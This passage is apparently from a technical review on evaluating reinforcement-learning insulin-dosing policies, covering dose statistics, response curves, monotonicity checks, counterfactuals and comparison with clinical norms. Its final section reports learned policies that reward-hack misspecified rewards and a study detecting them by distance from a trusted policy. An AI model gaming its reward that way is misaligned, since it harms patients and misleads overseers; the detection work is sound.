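Dividing by body weight matters because the virtual patients in Fox and colleagues' study need between 16 and 60 units of insulin a day. Without this adjustment, the total dose mostly reflects which patient is being treated.

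The basal share is hard to calculate for many learned policies because they return a single dose at each step, whereas a pump records basal and bolus insulin separately. The evaluator has to split the insulin by timing, as in the table, or by size. *Conformance Verification for Neural Network Models of Glucose-Insulin Dynamics* (Kushner, Sankaranarayanan and Breton, 2020) classes pump doses below 0.1 units as basal. In its records from people with type 1 diabetes, 98 percent of the five-minute insulin values were below that threshold. The average dose size therefore describes almost nothing about the dosing, and the size bands are more useful.

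For insulin on board, Zhang, Que and Wang (2026), in *PMB-NN*, use a formula that needs only the log:

IOB(t + 5) = e^(−5/240) × IOB(t) + D(t)

Here t is the time in minutes and D(t) is the dose at that time. About 2 percent of the active insulin disappears at each five-minute step, and half is gone after 166 minutes. The formula starts removing insulin at once, but a real dose has barely begun to act after a few minutes, so the formula probably understates the insulin remaining from recent doses a little. *From Prediction to Practice* (Namazi and Shakeri, 2026) estimates the remaining insulin with a two-compartment curve instead.

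A steady basal rate also builds up insulin on board. At 1 unit an hour, the formula settles at about 4 units, which the patient needs just to keep glucose stable. Only insulin above that amount can lower glucose.

### Two logs with the same time in range

Suppose the person in the worked bolus example weighs 70 kg, needs 1 unit of background insulin an hour, and eats 60 g of carbohydrate at 7 am, 1 pm and 7 pm. Two invented policies both keep glucose in range 75 percent of the time.

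The steady policy gives 1 unit an hour in equal five-minute doses, plus a dose of 6 units 15 minutes after each meal. It could give up to 10 units in a step, while the pulsing policy can give at most 2. The pulsing policy gives 2 units at every even hour, day and night, and another 2 units at each of 25, 35, 45 and 55 minutes after a meal. These four meal doses total 8 units for a meal that needs 6, so the patient eats 20 g of sugar each time to avoid a low.

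| Statistic for one day | Steady policy | Pulsing policy |
|---|---|---|
| Time in range | 75% | 75% |
| Total daily dose | 42 units (0.60 per kg) | 48 units (0.69 per kg) |
| Basal share | 57% | 50% |
| Largest dose | 6 units | 2 units |
| Insulin given in doses of 1 unit or more | 43% | 100% |
| Steps with no insulin | 0% | 92% |
| Steps at the maximum dose | 0% | 8% |
| Delay from meal to half the insulin | 15 minutes | 45 minutes |
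| Highest insulin on board before a dose of 1 unit or more | 5.7 units | 12.7 units |
| Insulin given below 100 mg/dL and falling | 1.5 units | 6 units |

The last row assumes that glucose was below 100 mg/dL and falling for 90 minutes under the steady policy, and at three of the doses under the pulsing policy.

The total daily dose shows the 6 surplus units that the patient offsets with sugar. The basal share hardly differs between the two policies, but only because the evaluator split the insulin by timing. If the evaluator had split it by dose size, the basal share would still be 57 percent for the steady policy but zero for the pulsing policy.

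The pulsing policy works like a switch, giving either nothing or the 2-unit maximum, so its largest dose alone makes it look more cautious than it is. Because the 2-unit limit sets the size of every dose, raising the limit could change the dosing considerably without retraining the network.

Insulin on board shows how doses stack. Under the pulsing policy, it peaks at 12.7 units at 8 pm, when the policy gives its routine evening dose five minutes after the last of four meal doses. About 4 of those units are the background level, and most of the rest is dinner insulin that has barely begun to work. Under the steady policy, insulin on board is only about 1.7 units above the background level at the time of the dinner bolus.

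The figures for insulin given while glucose is falling need more careful interpretation. The steady policy's 1.5 units are ordinary basal insulin, and that policy could stop at the next step if glucose kept falling, whereas the pulsing policy has already delivered two hours' worth.

### Timing after meals in Fox and colleagues' study

Fox and colleagues gave one of the clearer descriptions of a learned policy's dosing. They averaged the insulin given at each moment after a meal. This average dose peaked at 30 minutes under their learned policy and at roughly 60 minutes under the PID controller. The learned policy gave 54.7 percent of the day's insulin in the hour after meals, compared with 48.5 percent for the standard formula and 47.3 percent for the PID controller with formula boluses.

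The earlier peak supports the view of Fox and colleagues that the learned policy responds quickly to meals. The percentages are weaker evidence, because the share of insulin given after meals also rises when a policy gives less at other times. Suppose the formula gives a patient 50 units a day, 24.25 of them in the hour after meals. A policy that gave the same amount after meals but 5.7 units fewer during the rest of the day would also reach 54.7 percent. The learned policy left glucose above 180 mg/dL for slightly longer than the formula did, which is consistent with giving less insulin overall. Each method's total daily dose would show whether the learned policy gave more insulin after meals or less at other times.

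The share of insulin delivered after meals also depends on the number of meals. With six meals, the hours after meals can cover a quarter of the day, so even a constant infusion would deliver up to 25 percent of its insulin in those hours.

An average curve can't show how consistent a policy's timing is. A policy that responds to every meal after 30 minutes has the same average delay as one that responds to half of them after 10 minutes and the other half after 50. The evaluator therefore needs the delay for each meal. Some delays may be negative, because a policy that has learned a regular meal schedule may start dosing before the meal.

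### Policy plots in a 2024 study

Wang and Gu (2024) plotted the doses from ten test episodes in *An Improved Strategy for Blood Glucose Control Using Multi-Step Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They reused Basu and colleagues' task, including its 5-unit limit on doses and its rule that an episode ends when glucose passes 200 mg/dL. Their network learned from the rewards of 16 consecutive steps instead of one, because the effect of a dose takes many steps to appear. They report that glucose was in the target range for 85.62 percent of the test time, 28.7 percent higher than for Effective-DQN.

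In the plots, both policies mostly gave the lowest dose. The new policy gave it more often, and sooner after glucose began to rise. It sometimes raised the dose slightly around a meal. Wang and Gu note that almost all the episodes ended because food pushed glucose up suddenly. The 85.62 percent was therefore measured mostly over the time before control failed, and excludes the high glucose that would have followed.

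They suggest two possible reasons for the small doses around large meals: even the maximum dose might not prevent high glucose, or the policy might have seen too few large meals in training because these tended to end the episode. The plots fit the second explanation better. If the 5-unit limit were holding the policy back, it would often give 5 units, but its doses stayed near the bottom of the range.

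The input for past insulin, a running total, may also encourage frequent dosing. Wang and Gu multiply this total by 0.95 at each step, so it halves in about 14 steps, compared with 69 for the 0.99 that Basu and colleagues used. If a step lasts three minutes, the total halves in about 40 minutes, before a dose reaches its peak effect. Two hours after a 5-unit dose, the total is down to about 0.6 units, although much of the insulin is still working.

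### A policy that was easier to interpret

*Comparing Deterministic and Stochastic Reinforcement Learning for Glucose Regulation* (Timms, Hettiarachchi and Suominen, 2025) measured how closely doses followed recent glucose and insulin in policies trained with two learning algorithms, PPO and twin delayed deep deterministic policy gradient (TD3). A PPO policy is stochastic, drawing each dose at random from a distribution that depends on its inputs, whereas a TD3 policy always returns the same dose for the same inputs.

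They tested both in simglucose on 10 adolescents and 10 adults, running 1,500 one-day simulations per patient. Each day included three meals that they did not announce to the policies. The benchmark was the standard formula, which received perfect meal information. A run counted as a failure if glucose left the sensor's range of 40 to 600 mg/dL.

| Method in Timms and colleagues | Adolescents: % in range | Adolescents: % failing | Adults: % in range | Adults: % failing |
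|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard formula | 71.4 | 0 | 71.0 | 0.4 |
| PPO (stochastic) | 63.7 | 4.9 | 69.1 | 2.8 |
| TD3 (deterministic) | 61.0 | 25.6 | 62.8 | 18.4 |

For the adolescents, Timms and colleagues then correlated each dose with the previous hour's 12 glucose readings and 12 doses, which were also the policies' inputs. PPO's correlations stayed within about ±0.3. TD3's doses had strong positive correlations with both past glucose and past insulin, and its dose curve was smooth. Timms and colleagues therefore consider TD3 easier to interpret, although it usually performed worse and failed in about a quarter of the adolescent runs. They suggest that smooth dosing kept it from reacting quickly to sudden changes in glucose. But they tested only one algorithm of each kind, so the performance gap could have come from some other difference in how the two train.

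PPO's doses may have depended on glucose despite their low correlations with it. If the random part of a dose has three times the standard deviation of the part that depends on glucose, the correlation can't exceed 1 ÷ √(1 + 3²), or about 0.32, however sensible the policy's response to glucose is. Fox and colleagues removed the random part of their policy before testing it, and doing the same for PPO would have made the comparison of interpretability fairer.

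TD3's positive correlation with past insulin is not necessarily a good sign either. At the same glucose level, a policy that accounts for insulin on board should give less insulin after a recent dose. Smooth dosing still produces a positive correlation, because large doses tend to follow large doses, but so does stacking. The two are hard to tell apart from a log alone because glucose and past insulin change together.

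### Response curves

A response curve plots a policy's dose against one input while the others stay fixed. The evaluator picks a starting situation, such as a steady glucose of 200 mg/dL with no carbohydrate and no insulin on board, then changes one input in small steps and records the dose at each value. This doesn't require a simulator, because a trained policy returns a dose for any inputs.

| Input raised | Expected change in dose | Standard formula, for the person in the worked example |
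|---|---|---|
| Glucose | Up or unchanged | 1 unit more per 40 mg/dL |
| Rate of rise in glucose | Up or unchanged | No change |
| Carbohydrate | Up or unchanged | 1 unit more per 10 g |
| Insulin on board | Down or unchanged | 1 unit less per unit, until the dose reaches zero |

A function is monotonic in an input if it never moves in the wrong direction as that input increases. Wrong turns, sudden jumps and long flat stretches in a response curve should be explained. The downturn above 300 mg/dL in Logé and colleagues' learned lunch rule would be easy to see on a response curve.

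One curve describes only one starting situation. To cover more, an evaluator can take many situations from the log, change an input in each, and count how often the dose moves in the expected direction. Zhang and colleagues apply this idea to models that forecast glucose. Their direction-plausible fraction is the share of tested situations in which the forecast moves as expected or stays the same. Because an unchanged output passes, a policy that never gave insulin would score a perfect 1 on all four inputs in the table. The evaluator therefore also needs the size of each change, which Zhang and colleagues calculate for their forecasts.

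### Histories that could not happen

Many policies take a history of glucose readings rather than a single value. Fox and colleagues' policy, for example, uses a recurrent network that processes four hours of glucose readings and insulin doses in order. Raising only the latest reading from 150 to 200 mg/dL would imply a jump of 50 mg/dL in five minutes, twice the fastest change that Kushner and colleagues consider reasonable, and the policy might respond more to the jump than to the higher level. The evaluator therefore has to supply a complete, believable four-hour history for each point on the response curve, for example by choosing recorded histories that end at different glucose levels.

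Varying insulin on board is harder. Suppose the evaluator adds 3 units to the dose from two hours ago but leaves every glucose reading unchanged. In a real patient, the extra insulin would have lowered glucose, so these readings imply that something offset it, probably a meal. A policy that receives no meal announcements could reasonably respond by giving more insulin, so a curve that rises with insulin on board is not always a fault. It is also worth rerunning the simulator from the earlier dose. This gives a consistent history, but glucose then changes along with the insulin, so the curve no longer isolates one input.

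Some combinations of inputs rarely occur, such as glucose at 300 mg/dL and falling fast with no active insulin. A network's dose there depends largely on how it extrapolates from other situations, and a bad dose may never matter. But an evaluator shouldn't discard a situation only because it is missing from the log. A blocked pump, for example, can cause glucose of 350 mg/dL with no active insulin, even if the simulator never produces that combination.

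### Does more insulin lower predicted glucose?

Researchers have tested monotonicity more thoroughly in glucose models than in dosing policies. The two are connected because a model predictive controller uses a glucose model's forecasts to choose doses. If the model has learned that insulin raises glucose, the controller may give insulin to someone whose glucose is already low.

Kushner and colleagues explain how a model could wrongly learn that insulin raises glucose. People take large boluses just before meals, and the food then raises their glucose. If the model's inputs include the insulin but not the meal, it may attribute the rise to the insulin.

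Three small neural networks were trained on sensor and pump records from a clinical trial to predict glucose an hour ahead from 30 minutes of glucose and insulin values. The first had an ordinary structure, and the second processed glucose and insulin separately at first. The third had the same split structure as the second but also restricted the signs of its weights so that extra insulin could never raise the predicted glucose.

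The test gave two identical copies of a network the same inputs, except that one insulin dose was up to 0.1 units larger in the second copy. An optimisation program then searched all permitted inputs for the largest difference between the two predictions. The network passed if extra insulin never raised the prediction for any permitted input. This is a much stronger check than plotting some curves, because it covers every permitted combination of inputs.

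Both unrestricted networks failed, and in the worst cases an extra 0.1 units of insulin raised predicted glucose by almost 25 mg/dL. The restricted network passed. Its root-mean-square error was 46 mg/dL, compared with 46 and 47 mg/dL for the other two, so comparing their accuracy would not have revealed the fault.

The search first produced an unconvincing counterexample, in which glucose zigzagged between 176 and 151 mg/dL before dropping to 77. Kushner and colleagues therefore repeated the test with 10,800 glucose histories from the trial data, and the violations were almost as large. In one history, glucose drifted from 81 to 72 mg/dL and then fell to 43. Raising a dose given 15 minutes earlier from 0.21 to 0.31 units raised the predicted glucose from 181 to 208 mg/dL. Even this history may contain a sensor error, because the final drop of 29 mg/dL in five minutes is faster than the researchers'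 own limit. The network may also have learned that people eat sugar when their glucose is low, often without recording it. Neither possibility makes the model safe for choosing doses. The violations were also larger at low and normal glucose than at high glucose, and a mistaken dose does the most immediate harm when glucose is low.

The side-by-side test would also work on a small policy network that outputs a dose. It is harder to apply to a recurrent network like Fox and colleagues', because this kind of search relies on networks built from straight-line pieces, and theirs uses curved internal functions.

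In 2026, Namazi and Shakeri found similar faults by comparing forecasts with a simulator. They ran pairs of episodes that shared the same virtual patient, history, future meals and random seed, and differed only in the insulin plan. They multiplied the basal rate by factors from 0 to 4, or added a bolus of up to three times the patient's usual size, and followed glucose for four hours. When the basal rate changed, several forecasters got the direction of the effect on glucose wrong in more than 90 percent of cases. The training data came from a simulated version of Control-IQ, a commercial hybrid system that adjusts basal insulin in response to glucose. More insulin therefore tended to accompany high or rising glucose, so a forecaster trained on these data could wrongly predict that extra insulin raises glucose.

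Some forecasters were better at getting the direction right for boluses, but when Namazi and Shakeri used them to choose doses, the chosen doses often led to higher glucose risk in the simulator. Similarly, a dosing policy could pass every monotonicity test and still give three times as much insulin as needed.

Zhang and colleagues used a looser constraint than fixed weight signs. They trained a network on records from 25 people and penalised it for disagreeing with a simple physiological model in which insulin always lowers glucose. When insulin was added at high glucose, a median of 85 percent of the network's glucose forecasts fell or stayed the same. When carbohydrate was added at low glucose, a median of 100 percent rose or stayed the same. The penalty therefore doesn't guarantee correct responses, since the network still predicted higher glucose after extra insulin in about one in seven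 high-glucose situations.

### Counterfactual trajectories

Response curves describe the dose in one situation, but a dose also changes the situations that follow. Dong, Zhang and Feng (2025), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Continuous Action Reinforcement Learning*, therefore ask which slightly different sequence of doses would have produced a better result. They start from a recorded trajectory τ, meaning a run of glucose states and doses, and look for an alternative τ′ that begins in the same state, earns more reward and changes the doses as little as possible:

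minimise D(τ, τ′) subject to G(τ′) > G(τ)

G is the cumulative reward, and the distance D adds up the relative change in each dose:

D = Σ |aᵢ − a′ᵢ| ÷ (|aᵢ| + δ)

Here aᵢ is the original dose at step i, a′ᵢ is the alternative, and δ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. In the paper's example, one hour of dosing had a reward of 12.8, and the best alternative had a reward of 13.7 at a distance of 1.13.

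The distance can be far larger for a change in timing than for a change in size. With δ = 0.01, halving a 1-unit dose adds about 0.5 to the distance. Moving the same dose one step later, to a step that had no insulin, adds about 101, because any insulin there is a huge relative change. A clinician would probably consider the three-minute delay the smaller change. If the original log contains many zeros, the method is therefore unlikely to produce a counterfactual that gives the same dose slightly earlier or later.

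Searching for each alternative separately would be slow, so Dong and colleagues train a new policy with TD3 to produce them. It learns to maximise the expected value of:

G(τ′) − λ × D(τ, τ′)

The weight λ, which they set to 1, balances extra reward against changes in dose. Because this trade-off replaces the strict requirement for a higher reward, they have to check afterwards whether each alternative increased the reward.

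A user can also fix the doses in certain states. In the diabetes experiment, one version had to give 0.03 units per three-minute step whenever glucose was below 100 mg/dL, and another had to follow the original policy in that range. During training, the program applies the required doses and returns control to the new policy once glucose is at least 100 mg/dL. The fixed dose illustrates the constraint but isn't a safe rule for lows, because it amounts to 0.6 units an hour and would continue even at 50 mg/dL, whereas Control-IQ can suspend insulin when it predicts a low.

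Dong and colleagues trained an original policy with PPO in the UVA/Padova simulator, for one virtual patient and then for three. They cut its record into one-hour trajectories and used 18 for training and 18 for testing. For each test trajectory, they generated ten alternatives and checked whether any earned more reward. For the single patient, the unconstrained method and the version with the fixed dose both found a higher-reward alternative in 53 percent of cases, compared with 44 percent when they reran the original policy.

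That comparison makes the result look modest. Because the simulation involves chance, rerunning the same policy can earn more reward by luck. Reruns alone did so for about 8 of the 18 trajectories, and the new method added one or two. With three patients, the success rates were 44 percent without the constraint, 48 percent with the fixed dose and 39 percent for reruns. *Exploring counterfactuals in continuous-action reinforcement learning* (2025), a summary on AIhub by the paper's first author, gives a success rate of over 50 to 80 percent, but this also covers a spacecraft-landing game where the method did much better.

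Dong and colleagues also compared the quality of the alternatives, counting one as advantageous if its gain in reward, relative to that of the best rerun, was larger than its relative change in doses. For the single patient, the unconstrained method found an advantageous alternative in 67 percent of the cases where both had found an improvement, the version with the fixed dose did so in 52 percent, and the version that followed the original policy below 100 mg/dL did so in none.

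The one-hour window is a serious limitation because most of the effect of a changed dose comes later. An alternative with more insulin can earn a higher reward by the end of the hour but then cause a low in the next hour. Longer trajectories would help, but the first author points out that the method penalizes changed doses only at the end of a trajectory, which may give too little guidance when training on long ones.

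The method also defines a better result as one with a higher reward. If the reward favours withholding insulin, as the cost proxy in Laidlaw and colleagues' study did, the closest improvement will usually be to withhold a little more. The alternatives are then useful for seeing what the reward favours, but a clinician shouldn't read them as advice.

A simpler counterfactual avoids both the luck and the dependence on reward. The evaluator removes or changes one dose and reruns the simulator with the same meals and random seed, as Namazi and Shakeri did with whole insulin plans. For the pulsing policy, the evaluator could remove the 8 pm dose and keep the other doses as recorded. If glucose stayed in range without the sugar the patient had been eating after dinner, that dose was surplus.

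## Comparing doses with clinical norms

To judge whether a clinician should accept a policy, an evaluator needs something to compare its doses with. The natural choice is a clinical norm, meaning the dose that guidelines, standard formulas or clinicians would give in the same situation. But a formula, a hospital record and a panel of experts can give different doses for the same patient at the same hour, so the verdict depends partly on which of them the evaluator picks.

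### Formulas, recorded doses and expert review

| Norm | What it assumes | Errors it can bring in |
|---|---|---|
| Formula or guideline | Patients with the same few inputs need the same dose | Neglect of anything the formula leaves out, such as illness or exercise |
| Doses that clinicians gave | The treating clinicians dosed well and recorded it correctly | Habit, haste, and missing or vague entries |
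| Doses that experts recommend on review | The experts can tell what the patient needed | Hindsight, and differences of opinion between experts |

Clinics use different constants in their dosing formulas. *Safety and Performance of the Omnipod Hybrid Closed-Loop System* used the same constants as Fox and colleagues for new pump users, 500 for the carbohydrate ratio and 1,800 for the correction factor. The clinic in *Long-term efficacy and safety of sensor-augmented pump for type 1 diabetes* uses 450 and 1,700. For someone on 50 units a day who eats 60 g of carbohydrate at a glucose of 200 mg/dL, with a target of 120 and no insulin on board, the first pair of constants gives 8.2 units and the second gives 9.0. Both are starting values that clinicians adjust, so a clinician wouldn't object to a policy that differs from either by 10%.

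Guideline rules can be crude. In *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023) list the rules they used as a standard for hospital patients with type 2 diabetes, whose bodies usually still make insulin but respond poorly to it. One rule raises the daily long-acting dose by 2 units if fasting glucose is 110 to 139 mg/dL, by 4 units if it is 140 to 179, and by 6 units if it is 180 or higher. A reading of 140 instead of 139 therefore doubles the increase. The rule also ignores the current dose, so a 4-unit increase adds 40 percent for a patient on 10 units but 5 percent for a patient on 80. A policy that gave the first patient a smaller increase would break the rule, but the smaller increase would probably be right.

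The formula norm also changes over time. *Clinical Evaluation of a Novel CGM-Informed Bolus Calculator* compares the standard calculator with one that adjusts the dose for the direction glucose is moving. A policy that gives more insulin when glucose is rising departs from the standard calculator but may match the newer one. With either calculator, the 25 participants typically gave about nine in ten boluses exactly as recommended. Their recorded boluses are therefore mostly the formula's output, so comparing a policy with both the formula and the record doesn't provide two independent checks.

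Recorded doses show what clinicians did under ordinary pressure, with the information they had at the time. But Wang and colleagues point out that training a program to copy those doses assumes expert performance is optimal, which patients' results don't always support. Expert reviewers don't face the time pressure of the ward, but they are judging a patient they have never treated.

### The GLUCOSE evaluation

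Desman, Hong and colleagues (2025) compared one learned policy with all three norms in *A distributional reinforcement learning model for optimal glucose control after cardiac surgery*. The policy, called GLUCOSE, learned from hospital records to choose an insulin dose each hour during a patient's first day in intensive care. Surgery raises glucose in people without diabetes too, and only about 15 percent of the patients in the development data had a recorded diagnosis of type 1 or type 2 diabetes. They tested the policy on held-back patients from the same hospital (the internal set) and on 649 patients from a database covering many US hospitals (the external set). They excluded another 4,838 patients from the external set because the records didn't give exact drug doses.

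GLUCOSE's recommended dose exactly matched the treating clinicians' dose 27.3 percent of the time in the internal set and 20.3 percent in the external set. Patients whose recorded doses were closest to its recommendations had the most time in range, which Desman and colleagues take as a sign that following the policy could help. This is weak evidence, because patients whose glucose is easy to control could produce the correlation on their own. For example, a patient with steady glucose and no need for insulin would get zero units from both the clinician and the policy, and would stay in range either way.

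In the tenth of cases where GLUCOSE and clinicians differed most, average glucose was about 140 mg/dL. Clinicians in the internal set gave an average of 5.9 units an hour in these cases, while GLUCOSE recommended 1.8. Guidelines for critically ill patients aim for 140 to 180 mg/dL, so the smaller dose fits them better. That fit comes largely from the reward, which is highest between 140 and 180 and penalises a glucose of 100 about as much as one of 203. The clinicians may also have had reasons that don't show in the averages. If a patient needed 6 units an hour to stay at 140, cutting the dose to 2 would let glucose climb.

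Desman and colleagues then asked two endocrinologists, each with over ten years' experience, to recommend hourly doses for ten patients from each set. The average of the two became the reference, and the score was the mean absolute error (MAE):

MAE = (|a₁ − e₁| + |a₂ − e₂| + … + |aₙ − eₙ|) ÷ n

Here a is the dose being tested in a given hour, e is the endocrinologists' average for that hour, and n is the number of hours. In a second phase, two senior cardiac intensivists, two junior ones and two nurse practitioners recommended doses for the same patients.

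| Doses compared with the endocrinologists' average | Knew what happened later? | MAE in units, internal | MAE in units, external |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLUCOSE | No | 0.90 | 1.90 |
| Treating clinicians | No | 1.97 | 2.24 |
| Senior intensivists | Yes | 0.82 | 1.58 |
| Junior intensivists | Yes | 1.15 | 2.15 |
| Nurse practitioners | Yes | 1.23 | 2.28 |

GLUCOSE's doses were significantly closer to the endocrinologists' than the treating clinicians' doses were (p < 0.001 in the internal set and p = 0.003 in the external set). GLUCOSE did slightly worse than the senior intensivists and slightly better than the other two groups, but none of these differences was significant. Ten patients per set are too few to show that the policy matches a senior intensivist.

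The endocrinologists saw each patient's whole record, including the doses given and the glucose readings that followed. GLUCOSE received only the current state, which included up to four hours of earlier glucose readings. If a patient's glucose fell unexpectedly at 4 am, an endocrinologist who knows this will recommend less insulin at 2 am. A policy that gives an ordinary dose at 2 am then has a larger error, even if nobody at the bedside could have foreseen the fall. Desman and colleagues argue that this handicap makes the result more impressive. That is fair for the second phase, in which the intensivists and nurse practitioners had the same hindsight as the endocrinologists, but not for the comparison with the treating clinicians, who didn't have later readings either. The endocrinologists also knew what the treating clinicians had given, which may have drawn their recommendations towards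 those doses and made GLUCOSE's lead look smaller than it was.

Other details weaken the result. Desman and colleagues trained 200 policies and kept the one with the best estimated reward on the internal test patients, then drew the ten internal cases from the same group. The external set is therefore the cleaner test, and there GLUCOSE's error was 15 percent lower than the treating clinicians', compared with 54 percent lower in the internal set. The p-values are also hard to reconcile. In the external set, the gap between GLUCOSE and the treating clinicians is 0.34 units (p = 0.003), while the gap between GLUCOSE and the nurse practitioners is 0.38 units (p = 0.38). The tests probably treated the data differently, for instance by counting each hour as an independent observation in only one of them.

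No patient received the doses that GLUCOSE or the experts recommended. If GLUCOSE recommends 3 units fewer at one o'clock, the two o'clock reading in the record still reflects the clinician's larger dose. The comparison therefore treats each hour separately and can't reveal an insulin shortfall that builds up over the day, the danger that Laidlaw and colleagues illustrate.

In a third phase, two more senior intensivists rated every dosing plan for safety, effectiveness and acceptability without knowing who or what had produced it. They rated GLUCOSE's plans as comparable to or better than all the human plans. These ratings add to the MAE because a rater can approve a plan that differs from their own. But the initials of the raters and the endocrinologists match those of co-authors, so an independent panel should repeat the exercise.

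### What mean absolute error hides

Suppose the reference doses over six hours are 3 units in the second hour, 3 in the third and none in the others. Three hypothetical policies each have an MAE of 1 unit.

| Hour | Reference | One extra unit every hour | No insulin | Right doses, one hour late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 0 | 3 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
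| 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 6 | 12 | 0 | 6 |
| MAE | | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Average signed error | | +1 | −1 | 0 |

The first policy gives twice the insulin the patient needs. For the person in the worked bolus example, the 6 surplus units would lower glucose by 240 mg/dL. The second policy gives no insulin, and the third only gives it late. If the third policy were two hours late, its MAE would rise to 2 and it would score worse than giving no insulin.

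The signed error distinguishes overdosing from underdosing, but it is zero for the late policy. Comparing running totals shows the delay. The late policy is 3 units behind the reference by the end of the second hour and does not catch up until the fourth. An evaluator should therefore report the signed error and the largest gap in running totals alongside the MAE.

The example also shows that an MAE needs a baseline, such as the MAE of a policy that never gives insulin, which equals the average reference dose. Desman and colleagues don't give that average in the article's main text, but clinicians in the development data gave an average of 2.2 units an hour. If the endocrinologists recommended much less than 2.2 units, part of GLUCOSE's advantage could come simply from giving less insulin than the treating clinicians.

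### How far clinicians agree

A policy's error against a clinical norm is hard to interpret unless we know how much clinicians differ from one another. In *Adjusting insulin doses in patients with type 1 diabetes* (2018), Nimri, Dassau and colleagues measured how much physicians differ when adjusting pump settings. They sent three weeks of pump, sensor and fingerstick data from 15 patients to 26 physicians in 16 centres and asked each to adjust the basal rate, the carbohydrate ratio and the correction factor. They divided each setting into 24 hourly values, which gave 1,080 points for comparing any two physicians.

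| Setting | Same direction of change (%) | One changed it, the other didn't (%) | Opposite directions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basal rate | 41 | 47 | 12 |
| Carbohydrate ratio | 45 | 45.5 | 9.5 |
| Correction factor | 45.5 | 45 | 10 |

"Same direction" includes cases where both physicians left the setting alone. If physicians chose at random between more insulin, less insulin and no change, they would agree 33 percent of the time and take opposite directions 22 percent of the time. The physicians in the study did not agree much more often than that, but they took opposite directions only about half as often. Physicians at the same centre agreed on roughly half the points, and senior physicians agreed no more than trainees did. Nimri and colleagues also cite a Dutch study of 190 care providers that found significant differences in the size of insulin adjustments for type 2 diabetes, even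 though guidelines exist and only basal insulin needed adjusting.

Physicians can agree much more when the data are clear. In one case, several correction boluses had failed to bring the patient's glucose down, and 92 percent of the physicians lowered the correction factor, which means more insulin per correction. A policy that recommended less insulin for this patient would need a good explanation. For most other points in the survey, if a policy departed from one physician's advice, that would only show that it disagreed with that physician.

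The physicians worked from digital records and didn't ask the patients about exercise, alcohol or stress, so some of their disagreement may come from guessing at missing facts. They also adjusted settings rather than individual doses. They might agree more readily that a particular bolus is dangerous, but the survey didn't cover this.

Nimri and colleagues ran the same comparison on the Advisor Pro, a program that recommends pump settings. Its recommendations matched physicians' on 41.5 to 48 percent of points, about as often as physicians agreed with each other. The team concluded that the program's advice doesn't differ from a physician's, but physicians differ so widely that this standard is easy to meet. Several team members also own stock in the program's maker. A later trial offers better support. According to the systematic review *Utility and precision evidence of technology*, people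 in that trial who followed an automated adviser for six months had time in range no worse than that of people whose doses physicians adjusted intensively.

### Expert review in type 2 diabetes

Wang and colleagues' policy, RL-DITR, recommends insulin injections for hospital patients with type 2 diabetes. Fifteen physicians at three levels of experience chose doses for 40 patients at 226 points, and a panel of three specialists, each with at least 15 years' experience, agreed on a reference dose for each point. The policy's mean absolute error from the reference doses was 1.18 units, compared with 1.46 for junior physicians, 1.27 for intermediate ones and 0.95 for senior ones.

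That 1.18 can't be compared directly with GLUCOSE's 0.9, because GLUCOSE doses every hour and RL-DITR chooses injections that can be as large as 40 units. Of the policy's doses, 81 percent moved in the same direction as the panel's and came within 20 percent of them, a figure that is easier to interpret. This agreement was partly a training goal, because Wang and colleagues penalised the policy for straying from the doses that clinicians had given. It is therefore weaker evidence of good judgement than the same agreement from a policy that had never seen clinicians' doses.

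The panel also compared whole plans for 40 cases from another hospital. It saw the policy's plan and the treating physician's without knowing which was which, and preferred the policy's in 64.2 percent of comparisons, and in 65.8 percent when it repeated the review at least two weeks later. A distance score would have penalized the policy for every difference from the treating physician, including those the panel considered improvements.

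Clinicians' acceptance of a policy's doses can change over time, however. Three endocrinologists reviewed 40 of the policy's plans at the bedside and found about 70 percent acceptable. They repeated the review after working with the system for at least two weeks, and the share they would adopt had risen by almost a third, to 77.5 percent. If the plans were the same, as the design suggests, the increase came from a change in the physicians' judgment. Wang and colleagues describe this as growing trust, but it could equally be habituation, and the study can't distinguish the two.

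### Distance from a trusted policy

Expert review is slow, so a program could instead compare a new policy with one that people have already accepted. Pan and colleagues tested this as a way to detect reward hacking. In each situation a policy has an action distribution, meaning the probability it gives to each possible action. Call the new policy's distribution P and the trusted policy's Q, and let M be their average. The Jensen-Shannon divergence is:

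JSD = ½ × Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ ÷ mᵢ) + ½ × Σ qᵢ ln(qᵢ ÷ mᵢ)

The Hellinger distance, in the form that Pan and colleagues print, is:

H = ½ × Σ (√pᵢ − √qᵢ)²

Textbooks usually call this version of the Hellinger distance the squared Hellinger distance. Both it and the divergence are zero when the distributions are identical. The divergence can reach ln 2, or about 0.69, with natural logarithms, and the Hellinger distance can reach 1. Suppose that at some glucose reading the trusted policy gives no insulin with probability 0.9 and 2 units with probability 0.1, while the new policy gives each dose with probability 0.5. The divergence is 0.10 and the Hellinger distance is 0.11.

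Pan and colleagues scored each policy by running it and computing, at regular steps, what the trusted policy would have done in the same situation. They summarised the distances between the two policies over the run by their mean or by their range, the largest minus the smallest. One member of the team had labelled each policy acceptable or problematic from its true reward and left out the ambiguous ones, which made the task easier. The scores below are the chance that a detector ranks a random problematic policy above a random acceptable one, so guessing would score 50 percent.

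| Task | Policies (problematic) | Mean JSD | Mean Hellinger | Range of Hellinger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merging traffic, reward terms wrongly weighted | 10 (7) | 81.0% | 81.0% | 76.2% |
| Merging traffic, speed measured only near the merge | 16 (9) | 74.6% | 74.6% | 57.1% |
| Merging traffic, speed in place of commute time | 23 (7) | 52.7% | 55.4% | 71.4% |
| Traffic bottleneck, reward terms wrongly weighted | 12 (9) | 88.9% | 88.9% | 74.1% |
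| Epidemic restrictions, political cost left out | 13 (6) | 45.2% | 59.5% | 88.1% |

The scores run from 45 to 89 percent, and no detector did well on every task. In the third task, larger networks kept a car waiting on the slip road. That failure was as blatant as any in the study, yet the two detectors that used the mean did barely better than guessing. The samples are also small. The bottleneck task had only three acceptable policies and so 27 pairs to rank, and reversing one would move the score by almost 4 points.

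Pan and colleagues didn't include their glucose task in this test, so the scores aren't direct evidence about insulin dosing. In the epidemic task, the range worked far better than the mean, possibly because the problematic policies differed from the trusted one at only a few moments. An insulin policy might likewise dose normally at 287 of the day's 288 steps and recklessly at the other, and taking the mean would mostly hide the reckless dose.

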